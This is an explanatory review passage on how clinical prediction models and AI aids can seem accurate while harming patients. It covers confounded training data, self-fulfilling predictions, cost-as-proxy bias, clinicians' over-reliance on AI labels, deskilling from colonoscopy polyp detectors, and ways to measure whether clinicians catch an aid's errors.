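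The records therefore showed how patients fared under usual care, but doctors needed to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 25 would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk is accurate for patients who will get intensive care, but could dangerously mislead a doctor deciding whether to send one home. A test on past data would favour this model, because one that predicted 25% would seem to overestimate the risk fivefold. Testing it on patients left out of its training data, even those from another hospital, doesn't help if they also received intensive care. Caruana (2022) notes that such a model would be good for a health insurer, which needs to know what happens under usual care.

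The researchers could have corrected the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients. They decided not to use the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and do well, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could fix this by changing a single weight.

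The networks were never used on patients, so the harm is hypothetical. Nobody observed the asthma pattern in the networks directly. The researchers inferred that the networks must have found it because the simpler method had.

### What a readable model can reveal

Caruana and his colleagues later returned to 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. They used a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

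$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each *f* with one subscript is a curve showing how much a feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination. A doctor can view every term as a graph. The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. On these records, the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the readable model was roughly as accurate as they were.

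The model's graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, but an expert could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Patients who had not had a common kidney test also had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy, so the model had learned partly from doctors' judgments of who was ill.

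Correcting the error is harder than finding it. If hospitals sent few patients with asthma home, the records contain too little data to estimate those patients' risk without hospital care, so a doctor has to judge what the new value should be. Deleting the asthma graph may also leave part of the pattern in place, because the model has separate features for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which many people with asthma also have.

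A graph also helps only if someone finds it odd. The asthma rule contradicts what most people would expect, but a false pattern that matched the doctors' expectations could pass unnoticed. Still, the developers could study the whole model before anyone used it and ask doctors about one graph at a time, which put them in a better position than the clinicians who saw heat maps in the first Michigan experiment.

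### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the pneumonia project, care given before the model existed distorted the records. Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, the model itself affects care, and therefore the outcomes that evaluators later compare with its predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 of 200 seriously ill patients as likely to die. With full care for everyone, 60 of the flagged patients die. The hospital then limits care for flagged patients, perhaps by no longer moving them to intensive care, and 90 of the next 100 flagged patients die. Nothing changes for unflagged patients.

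| | Full care for everyone | Limited care for flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 60 | 90 |
| Deaths among 100 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 82% |
| Specificity | 67% | 89% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Every measure of accuracy improves, although 30 more patients have died. Nothing in the records distinguishes those 30 from the 60 who would have died anyway. The doctors see nine out of ten predictions of death come true, so as far as they can tell, they have good reason to trust the next one.

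Even a model that flags patients at random would seem to work if clinicians limited care for the patients it flagged. If 40 of every 100 patients die with full care, whether flagged or not, the model's AUROC is 0.50. If limiting care raises deaths among flagged patients to 70 per 100, the AUROC rises to 0.65.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically when a model can harm patients while still predicting accurately. In the simplest case, doctors treated everyone before the model was introduced, and the model leads them to treat only the group with the better predicted outcome. If the treatment helps both groups and the mix of patients stays the same, the group that loses the treatment does worse, but the model's AUROC cannot fall. This holds however accurate the model was on past data,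 so a successful test at another hospital does not rule out the harm.

Suppose a hypothetical hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, and these are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now excludes the patients who would benefit and treats those who gain little. Patients with fast-growing tumours die even sooner than before, which makes the model's predictions look better. Doctors do use some scores this way, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile. Withholding the treatment does no harm if it really does nothing for them.

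A higher AUROC after a model is introduced can also be a good sign, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat because of the model.

| Treated because of the model | Treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Only patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Only patients expected to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
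| Only patients expected to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes a typical early-warning system. If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of those patients die. Their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, so the model separates the two groups less well. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might then switch off an aid that was saving lives.

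Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility offers a new way to interpret results such as the low AUROC that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's sepsis model. It probably explains little of that result, because the model flagged only a fifth of patients with sepsis before doctors had begun to act.

Calibration is a more informative measure. A model is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the patients it gives a 60% risk of death go on to die. In the invented hospital, a model that had predicted 60% for the flagged patients would no longer be calibrated, because 90% of them now die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that stays calibrated after its introduction either has not changed anyone's treatment or has changed it only where treatment made no difference. But researchers check calibration much less often than AUROC. And if the model had wrongly predicted 90%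 from the start, limiting care would have made it look perfectly calibrated.

These proofs assume a simplified setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients, and in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real doctors treat some patients and not others, and they don't always follow a score. The proofs show that accuracy can rise while patients are harmed, but because the work contains no patient data, it can't show how often this happens.

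### Retraining on altered outcomes

A hospital that sees that 90% of flagged patients died, not the predicted 60%, may conclude that the model was too optimistic. If the model's developers then retrain it on the new records, the next version will predict 90%. A doctor who might have argued for full care at a predicted risk of 60% is less likely to do so at 90%.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this cycle with an invented case. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung injury and an earlier stem-cell transplant, so the hospital doesn't offer ECMO, and the patient dies. After five years of such decisions, developers retrain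 the model, and it estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved greatly in the meantime, but the hospital's records can't show whether it would now save these patients, because none of them received it.

Retraining can also do harm when the aid has worked well. Suppose a model alerts doctors that 100 patients on a ward each have a 40% risk of septic shock. Doctors treat them early, and only 10 develop it. The model appears to have overestimated the risk fourfold, although 40 would have developed shock without early treatment. If developers retrain the model on these outcomes, it will give similar patients a 10% risk, which may be too low to trigger an alert. Without an alert, doctors will stop treating these patients early, and 40 in every 100 will go into shock. Like the pneumonia program, the retrained model underestimates the risk because treatment improved the outcomes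 it was trained on.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this in simulations. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), they took a published model and altered the records as if doctors had treated more of the patients it flagged. The more often doctors intervened and the better the treatment worked, the further the model's AUROC fell, although the model itself had not changed. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive care data in which models that predicted kidney injury and death impaired both their own performance and that of other models. One model can spoil another's data because both rely on the same records. If a kidney alert leads doctors to give more fluid, for example, a model that predicts death will encounter patients unlike those in its training data. Akhil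 Vaid, who worked on the simulation, calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

Developers in Scotland have had to deal with this problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, a national score. While researchers were developing it, family doctors could see patients' scores from the third version and may have acted to keep high-scoring patients out of hospital. If they succeeded, those patients would look low-risk in the new training data.

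Keeping old records is one partial remedy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a study of feedback loops that found retraining on the full history more robust than updating on recent data alone. Older records include patients whose care the model had not yet influenced, but they also reflect older treatments. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. It also suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome. Those patients may not be typical, though, because their doctors often had some reason to expect a better outcome.

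A hospital can also compare patients just above the model's threshold with those just below it. If the hospital limits care above a predicted death risk of 50%, patients at 49% and 51% should be nearly alike except for the flag. If 40% of patients just below the threshold die and 55% of those just above it die, the policy is probably causing deaths. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) adapts this method to models that change over time, and its simulations gave stable results with 3,000 patients. But the comparison covers only patients near the threshold, so it can't show whether the model is harming patients whose predicted risk is close to 100%.

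Van Amsterdam worked on both papers about feedback loops, and both recommend a more direct test. A hospital system would randomly choose which units or caregivers can see the model's predictions and then compare the outcomes of all their patients. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

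In the examples so far, treatment distorted the outcomes doctors care about. A model can also predict the wrong outcome altogether. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated the result as a measure of need.

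Two people with the same four chronic diseases can have different medical costs. Care might cost $12,000 a year for a woman who sees specialists regularly and $7,000 for a man who has trouble getting appointments. Software that uses cost to rank need will rank the woman as needier even if it predicts both bills correctly, although the man may need help more. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so such software ranked White patients as needier on a large scale.

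The software would probably have passed an ordinary accuracy test. *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, states that it predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients, as its designers intended. More data or a better method would only have made it more accurate at predicting costs. The clinicians running a help programme were also unlikely to notice the error, because they were shown patients with high scores and not the people the software had wrongly ranked low.

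The researchers found the bias by using a different measure, comparing how ill people with the same score were from signs such as uncontrolled disease. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that correcting the disparity would raise the figure for Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The slides make clear that these are the shares of the selected patients who are Black.

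Records of illness have gaps too, because someone who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. That would make the man in the example look healthier than he is, so comparing patients by their diagnoses could understate the bias. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products reach patients. His team was working with the software's developer on a solution.

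### Do physicians learn from what happens to their patients?

Doctors might notice such errors without a formal evaluation, because they see which of their patients recover. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments. They recruited 241 physicians and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks. The participants averaged more than ten years' experience.

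Each physician had 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and could give each one a drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

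After the last patient, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug, which was 50 in the first experiment. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
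|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug much more often to patients labelled highly sensitive and rated it about 20 points higher for them. In the first experiment, the drug worked, so the lower treatment rate in the low-sensitivity group led to about five fewer recoveries among its 30 patients.

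The physicians' own decisions made the false labels look true. Suppose a doctor treats 80% of one group and 50% of the other with the drug from the first experiment:

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 60\%$$

$$0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 45\%$$

More patients recovered in the group labelled highly sensitive, which appeared to confirm the label, but this was only because more patients in that group received the drug. At the average treatment rates in the experiment, a physician would have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 14 among the other 30. To detect the error, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone, which were about 70% in both groups.

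That trap cannot explain the second experiment, in which 70% of both groups recovered with or without the drug. The physicians may have judged the drug by counting the patients who took it and got better. They had given it twice as often to patients labelled highly sensitive, so there would have been about 16 such recoveries in that group and about 8 in the low-sensitivity group. People who judge a treatment this way overlook how many patients recover without it. The physicians could have seen this in their own results, since they had left about 19 patients in the low-sensitivity group untreated and about 13 of them had recovered. Physicians who used the drug more also tended to rate it higher, though they may have used it more because they already believed it worked.

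The exact ratings may partly reflect how physicians interpreted the scale. A physician who saw 70% of treated patients recover might reasonably answer 70 when asked how effective the drug was, and the ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70 in both experiments. This interpretation could explain part of the overestimate, but not the gap between the groups, because treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

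It is also unclear how much the physicians learned, because they rated the drug only at the end. They might have started out expecting a much larger difference between the groups and partly corrected themselves. With only sixty patients, about 27 of them treated in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates could easily differ by 14 points by chance. A physician who trusted the label at first therefore had limited grounds for abandoning it, but the failure to notice that the drug was useless is harder to excuse.

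The participants were self-reported doctors from the survey platform Prolific. They had no history, test results or knowledge of the disease to check the label against, and they weren't told whether anyone had validated the AI system. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it may therefore have been sensible. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a person, so they can't show that physicians trusted the labels because a computer had produced them. A year earlier, the researchers had found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the classification to AI. In the first new experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

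A doctor treating real patients knows more about each of them and might notice that a label doesn't fit. But real outcomes are harder to learn from. In the experiments, each result appeared as soon as the physician had decided, and the patients differed only in their labels. A hospital doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a treatment worked, or never learn because the patient has gone home. The patients who received the treatment will also usually have differed from the start from those who didn't.

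## Colonoscopy: what happens when the aid is switched off

Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, learn from the laboratory what kind of polyp they removed, but nobody tells them about the polyps they missed. In 2025, a Polish study reported that endoscopists who had begun working with a polyp detector found fewer precancerous growths on days when it was off. The detector may have caused deskilling, a loss of unaided ability, in the people who were supposed to catch its mistakes. But the result has other possible explanations, and later studies have not found a lasting loss.

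### What a polyp detector adds

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the tube. The endoscopist is looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A single examination misses about 26% of them, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). The bowel's shape hides some of the missed adenomas, and others appear on the screen but the endoscopist does not recognize them.

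A detector can help only with polyps that appear on the screen. Its neural network analyzes the video in real time and highlights anything that looks like a polyp, for example with a green box. The endoscopist then decides whether to remove it. Current detectors don't warn the endoscopist when the camera has passed a stretch of bowel without showing it properly.

Researchers usually judge colonoscopy by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Sánchez describes two randomized trials in which a detector raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. *Colorectal Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of 28 trials that found a relative increase of 20%.

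Gains in routine practice can be much smaller. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covered about 17,600 examinations, the adenoma detection rate was 29.5% with a detector and 27.3% without. The additional adenomas are mostly tiny. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that detectors reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it.

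### Before and after at four Polish centres

Four Polish centres introduced a detector in late 2021 for a trial in which the equipment automatically switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the detector in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when staff were getting used to the detector. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

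| | Before introduction | After introduction, detector off | After introduction, detector on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations with at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the detector, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but only about 90 were found in total, too few to rule out a moderate change.

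### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may not have been busier overall, because these figures don't include the screening examinations they no longer had to do. But the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

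Patients examined without the detector had a median age of 62 before its introduction and 59 afterwards. This age difference matters because endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment for age only distinguished between these two groups, so it could miss smaller shifts in age. For 37% of patients, the researchers did not know the reason for the examination.

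The results with the detector on also suggest the patients may have changed. In a separate randomized trial, the same product had raised adenoma detection by about 20%. If patients and endoscopists had stayed the same, the rate with the detector on should have been about 34%. Instead it was 25.3%, lower than the endoscopists' rate without the aid a few months earlier, although this drop was not statistically significant after adjustment. The endoscopists may have searched so much less carefully that the detector could not make up for it, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. The data fit either explanation.

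Much of the fall also came from the five female endoscopists, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the women had kept their original rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. Five people are too few to show that sex matters. They started with an unusually high rate, so, like the best readers in the British mammography trial, they might have done somewhat worse the next time anyway. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why the centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls.

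The researchers defend their interpretation by pointing out that detection fell at all four centres, and that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to lose skill within a few months for some other reason. The share of men among the patients also rose, which should have increased the detection rate because men have more adenomas. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

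The researchers were more cautious in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, their published reply to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real. If it is, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of detectors, because their endoscopists also worked both with and without the aid. In the Polish data, the detector appears to help when compared with the 22.4% on days when it was off, but not when compared with the original 28.4%.

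### How an endoscopist could lose skill

An endoscopist who expects a box to appear may search less actively and look at fewer parts of the screen. They may also get less practice at judging doubtful spots, because they see the detector's output first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on an aid become less motivated and less focused without it, but the study had no data on eye movements or how long each inspection took.

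Of these possible causes, changed gaze has the most direct evidence. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of 21 people watching 29 colonoscopy videos with and without a detector. With the detector, their eyes travelled a shorter distance and they more often mistook normal bowel lining for a polyp. They spotted polyps about as quickly with the detector (a median of 2.90 seconds) as without it (2.97 seconds), although the detector took only 1.16 seconds.

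Where endoscopists look seems to affect what they find. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* links more gaze towards the edges of the screen with higher detection rates. GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomized trial in which a tracking system guided endoscopists' gaze towards the edges. These endoscopists had a detection rate of 53.3%, compared with 39.2% for the control group.

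However, Troya and colleagues measured gaze while people were using the detector, so their experiment doesn't show that the change persists once the detector is off. It also doesn't test whether people become worse at judging doubtful spots. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* used eye tracking to separate polyps that people never looked at from those they looked at but failed to recognize. Repeating that test after people had used a detector for several months could show whether their search or their judgment had deteriorated.

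Van de Sande and colleagues argue that less practice at one task need not be harmful if endoscopists put the freed attention to better use, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider the reduced practice unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need if the aid is absent or wrong.

### Studies since then

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without a detector, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more; they did not count adenomas.

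| | Before the detector | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the detector was removed than before it was introduced. But the confidence interval for the experienced group allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These endoscopists had also gained nothing from the detector, so they may not have relied on it much. Because the trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, it could not show whether endoscopists had become worse at finding them.

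The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists were still using the detector on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after an endoscopist stops using the aid. That would not help a hospital that keeps its detector, because its endoscopists need to notice what the detector misses while they are still using it.

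A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a centre with detectors in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without a detector, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

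This is the best evidence against a steady loss of skill, but the study had no group of endoscopists who never used a detector, so three years of extra experience could have hidden a harmful effect of using one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, adds that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the detector.

In the same data, endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without the detector and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that detectors may distract endoscopists from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers were small and the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so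 boxes around tiny polyps seem unlikely to have made endoscopists overlook half of them. But the adenoma detection rate could not reveal such a problem, because it counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one.

### Trainees who start with a detector

Experienced endoscopists can lose a skill, but trainees who always use a detector may never acquire it. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial warning that a detector could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until someone removes the detector.

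The little direct evidence available doesn't support this fear. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with a detector and three who had trained without one. After at least 500 supervised procedures, each performed 1,000 colonoscopies without aid. Those who had trained with the detector found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% versus 7.1%). The researchers suggest that checking the detector's frequent false alarms may have taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

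The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is less convincing than it looks. It is based on 6,000 patients, but the comparison is between two groups of three people, and the groups may have had different mentors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by 5 points whatever their training.

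The inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial clearly benefited while the detector was on, but they did not keep the gain. Their apparent improvement after its removal, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for who had done each examination and for differences between patients. The three endoscopists with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the average.

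This doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn, even though the endoscopists had gained more than a year's experience. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, even without a detector. All seven endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who uses a detector from the first day. A better test would randomly assign beginners to train with or without a detector and then compare their unaided work.

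### Why the loss stays hidden

While the detector is on, it can make up for the skill an endoscopist has lost. Suppose 100 adenomas appear on the screen over several months, and an endoscopist working alone would find 60 of them. With a detector that marks 85, the endoscopist removes all of those plus some of the 15 it misses. The table shows how many they find together if the endoscopist still notices 60% of the unmarked adenomas, and if that share falls to a third. The second row shows the totals after a faulty update, when the detector marks only 55.

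| | Endoscopist finds 60% of unmarked adenomas | Endoscopist finds a third of unmarked adenomas |
|---|---|---|
| Detector marks 85 of 100 | 94 | 90 |
| Detector marks 55 of 100 | 82 | 70 |

With a good detector, the loss of skill leads to only four more missed adenomas. The unit's records would show a large improvement on the original 60, so nobody would have reason to suspect a problem. After the update, the same loss of skill leads to 12 more missed adenomas. The endoscopist is less able to compensate for the detector's failure and less likely to notice that it has begun to miss polyps.

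Budzyń and colleagues measured endoscopists' detection with the aid off. They did not measure how many of the aid's misses endoscopists caught while it was on, so the link to oversight is an inference. The inference is plausible because noticing a polyp the aid hasn't marked takes the same search and judgment as working without the aid. It is also consistent with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong ratings.

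Patients' outcomes would reveal the loss late. A missed adenoma causes no symptoms at first, and doctors have often assumed that a cancer diagnosed more than four years after a colonoscopy grew from a new polyp. Ten-year data in GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* suggest that some of these cancers may come from polyps the endoscopist missed. By the time such a cancer is diagnosed, the endoscopist may have examined thousands of other patients. A unit could detect the loss much sooner by regularly switching the detector off and recording those results separately, provided it also checks whether its mix of patients has changed.

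## How to measure whether a team catches the aid's errors

Endoscopists' catch rate is the share of a polyp detector's errors that they catch while it is on. Switching the detector off shows only how well they work alone. Hospital records don't contain the catch rate, and many experiments measure something slightly different.

### Two rates and their baselines

A good catch rate alone proves little, because clinicians who ignore an aid keep their full ability to spot its errors. A study also needs to measure how often clinicians decide correctly when the aid is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the terms over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice.

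Each rate needs its own baseline, measured with clinicians working without the aid. Suppose clinicians decide whether each of 1,000 X-rays shows a fracture, and the aid is wrong on 100 of them.

| | Aid right (900 cases) | Aid wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right without the aid | 765 (85%) | 60 (60%) | 825 (82.5%) |
| Clinicians right with the aid | 855 (95%) | 35 (35%) | 890 (89%) |
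| Difference | +90 | −25 | +65 |

The catch rate is 35%. The clinicians accepted 65 of the aid's 100 errors, but they would have got 40 of those 100 cases wrong without the aid, so it added only 25 wrong decisions. Likewise, the aid added only 90 of the 855 correct decisions in the first column.

Overall accuracy rises by 6.5 percentage points while the number of caught errors falls from 60 to 35. A hospital that looked only at the last column would miss this drop. A clinician who always copied the aid would score 90%, slightly better than the team, but would catch none of the aid's errors.

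### What an override log leaves out

When the decision is yes or no, a clinician who disagrees with the aid has overridden it. The log in this example would show 80 overrides, made up of the 35 errors that clinicians caught and 45 correct outputs that they rejected. The 65 accepted errors are among the 920 cases in which clinician and aid agreed, and the log doesn't distinguish them from the 855 correct outputs that clinicians accepted.

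A panel could review all 80 overrides and find out which were right. That would tell the hospital whether the team does better than the aid would alone:

$$\text{team accuracy} - \text{aid accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct overrides} - \text{wrong overrides}}{\text{all cases}} = \frac{35 - 45}{1000} = -1\%$$

Counting the errors a team catches would not reveal the catch rate, because 35 caught errors could be 35 out of 40 or 35 out of 300. The number of overrides is no better, because a drop from 80 to 40 might mean that the aid improved or that the clinicians stopped checking it.

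### How the aid's error rate changes the result

In the example, the aid adds 10 percentage points to clinicians' accuracy where it is right and takes away 25 where it is wrong. If these rates stay fixed and the aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases, its net effect in percentage points is

$$10(1-e) - 25e = 10 - 35e$$

The aid helps as long as *e* is below 10/35, or about 28.6%.

| Share of cases in which the aid is wrong | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid | Net effect (points) |
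|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.75% | 92% | +8.25 |
| 10% | 82.5% | 89% | +6.5 |
| 30% | 77.5% | 77% | −0.5 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 65% | −7.5 |

The clinicians are equally susceptible in every row, so the difference in error frequency alone is enough to turn a useful aid into a harmful one. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their mammography suggestions wrong after the first ten, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the ChatGPT recommendations. Researchers have a good reason to use such high error rates, because at a rate of 5% a participant who reads 40 cases would see only two errors. Such experiments can show how clinicians respond when an aid is wrong, but their overall scores can't establish whether an aid with a realistic error rate does net harm.

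A team's catch rate may depend on how often the aid errs. People may grow suspicious and catch more errors when every third case contains one, and stop looking when they see only one a month. An experiment with many errors would then overestimate the catch rate in ordinary practice. But people might also catch fewer errors in an experiment because missing one has no consequences.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. At an error rate of 10%, the team gains 90 correct decisions from the aid and loses 25. If each of the 25 did more than 3.6 times as much harm as each of the 90 did good, the aid would do more harm than good even though accuracy had risen. Missing a cancer could easily be that much worse than recalling a healthy woman.

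### What different study designs can show

Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 86 compared clinicians working with and without an aid. The other 54 used interviews, surveys or other designs that can't show how clinicians perform without the aid. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that comparing clinicians with and without an aid matters more for practice than whether the software outperforms physicians. But each group's average performance doesn't show how often clinicians catch the aid's errors unless the researchers also separate the cases by whether the aid was right.

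In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge four children's records for autism, two with software that highlights relevant behaviour and suggests a diagnosis and two without. Different clinicians saw the same record with and without the software, which provides a baseline for the cases the software gets wrong. Accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had completed their training were right 67% of the time, and trainees were never right. The percentages imply only about six decisions by trained clinicians and four by trainees, so the contrast justifies a larger study but supports little else.

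Another way to get a baseline is to have each clinician answer first, then show the advice and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four informative outcomes. A clinician who starts out right can keep or abandon the answer when the aid contradicts it, and one who starts out wrong can adopt the aid's correct answer or refuse it. Researchers turn these into two rates:

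$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{correct first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

Neither rate includes cases in which the clinician's first answer matches the aid's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves these out because they don't clearly show reliance. A clinician who agreed with the aid from the start would probably have given the same final answer without it.

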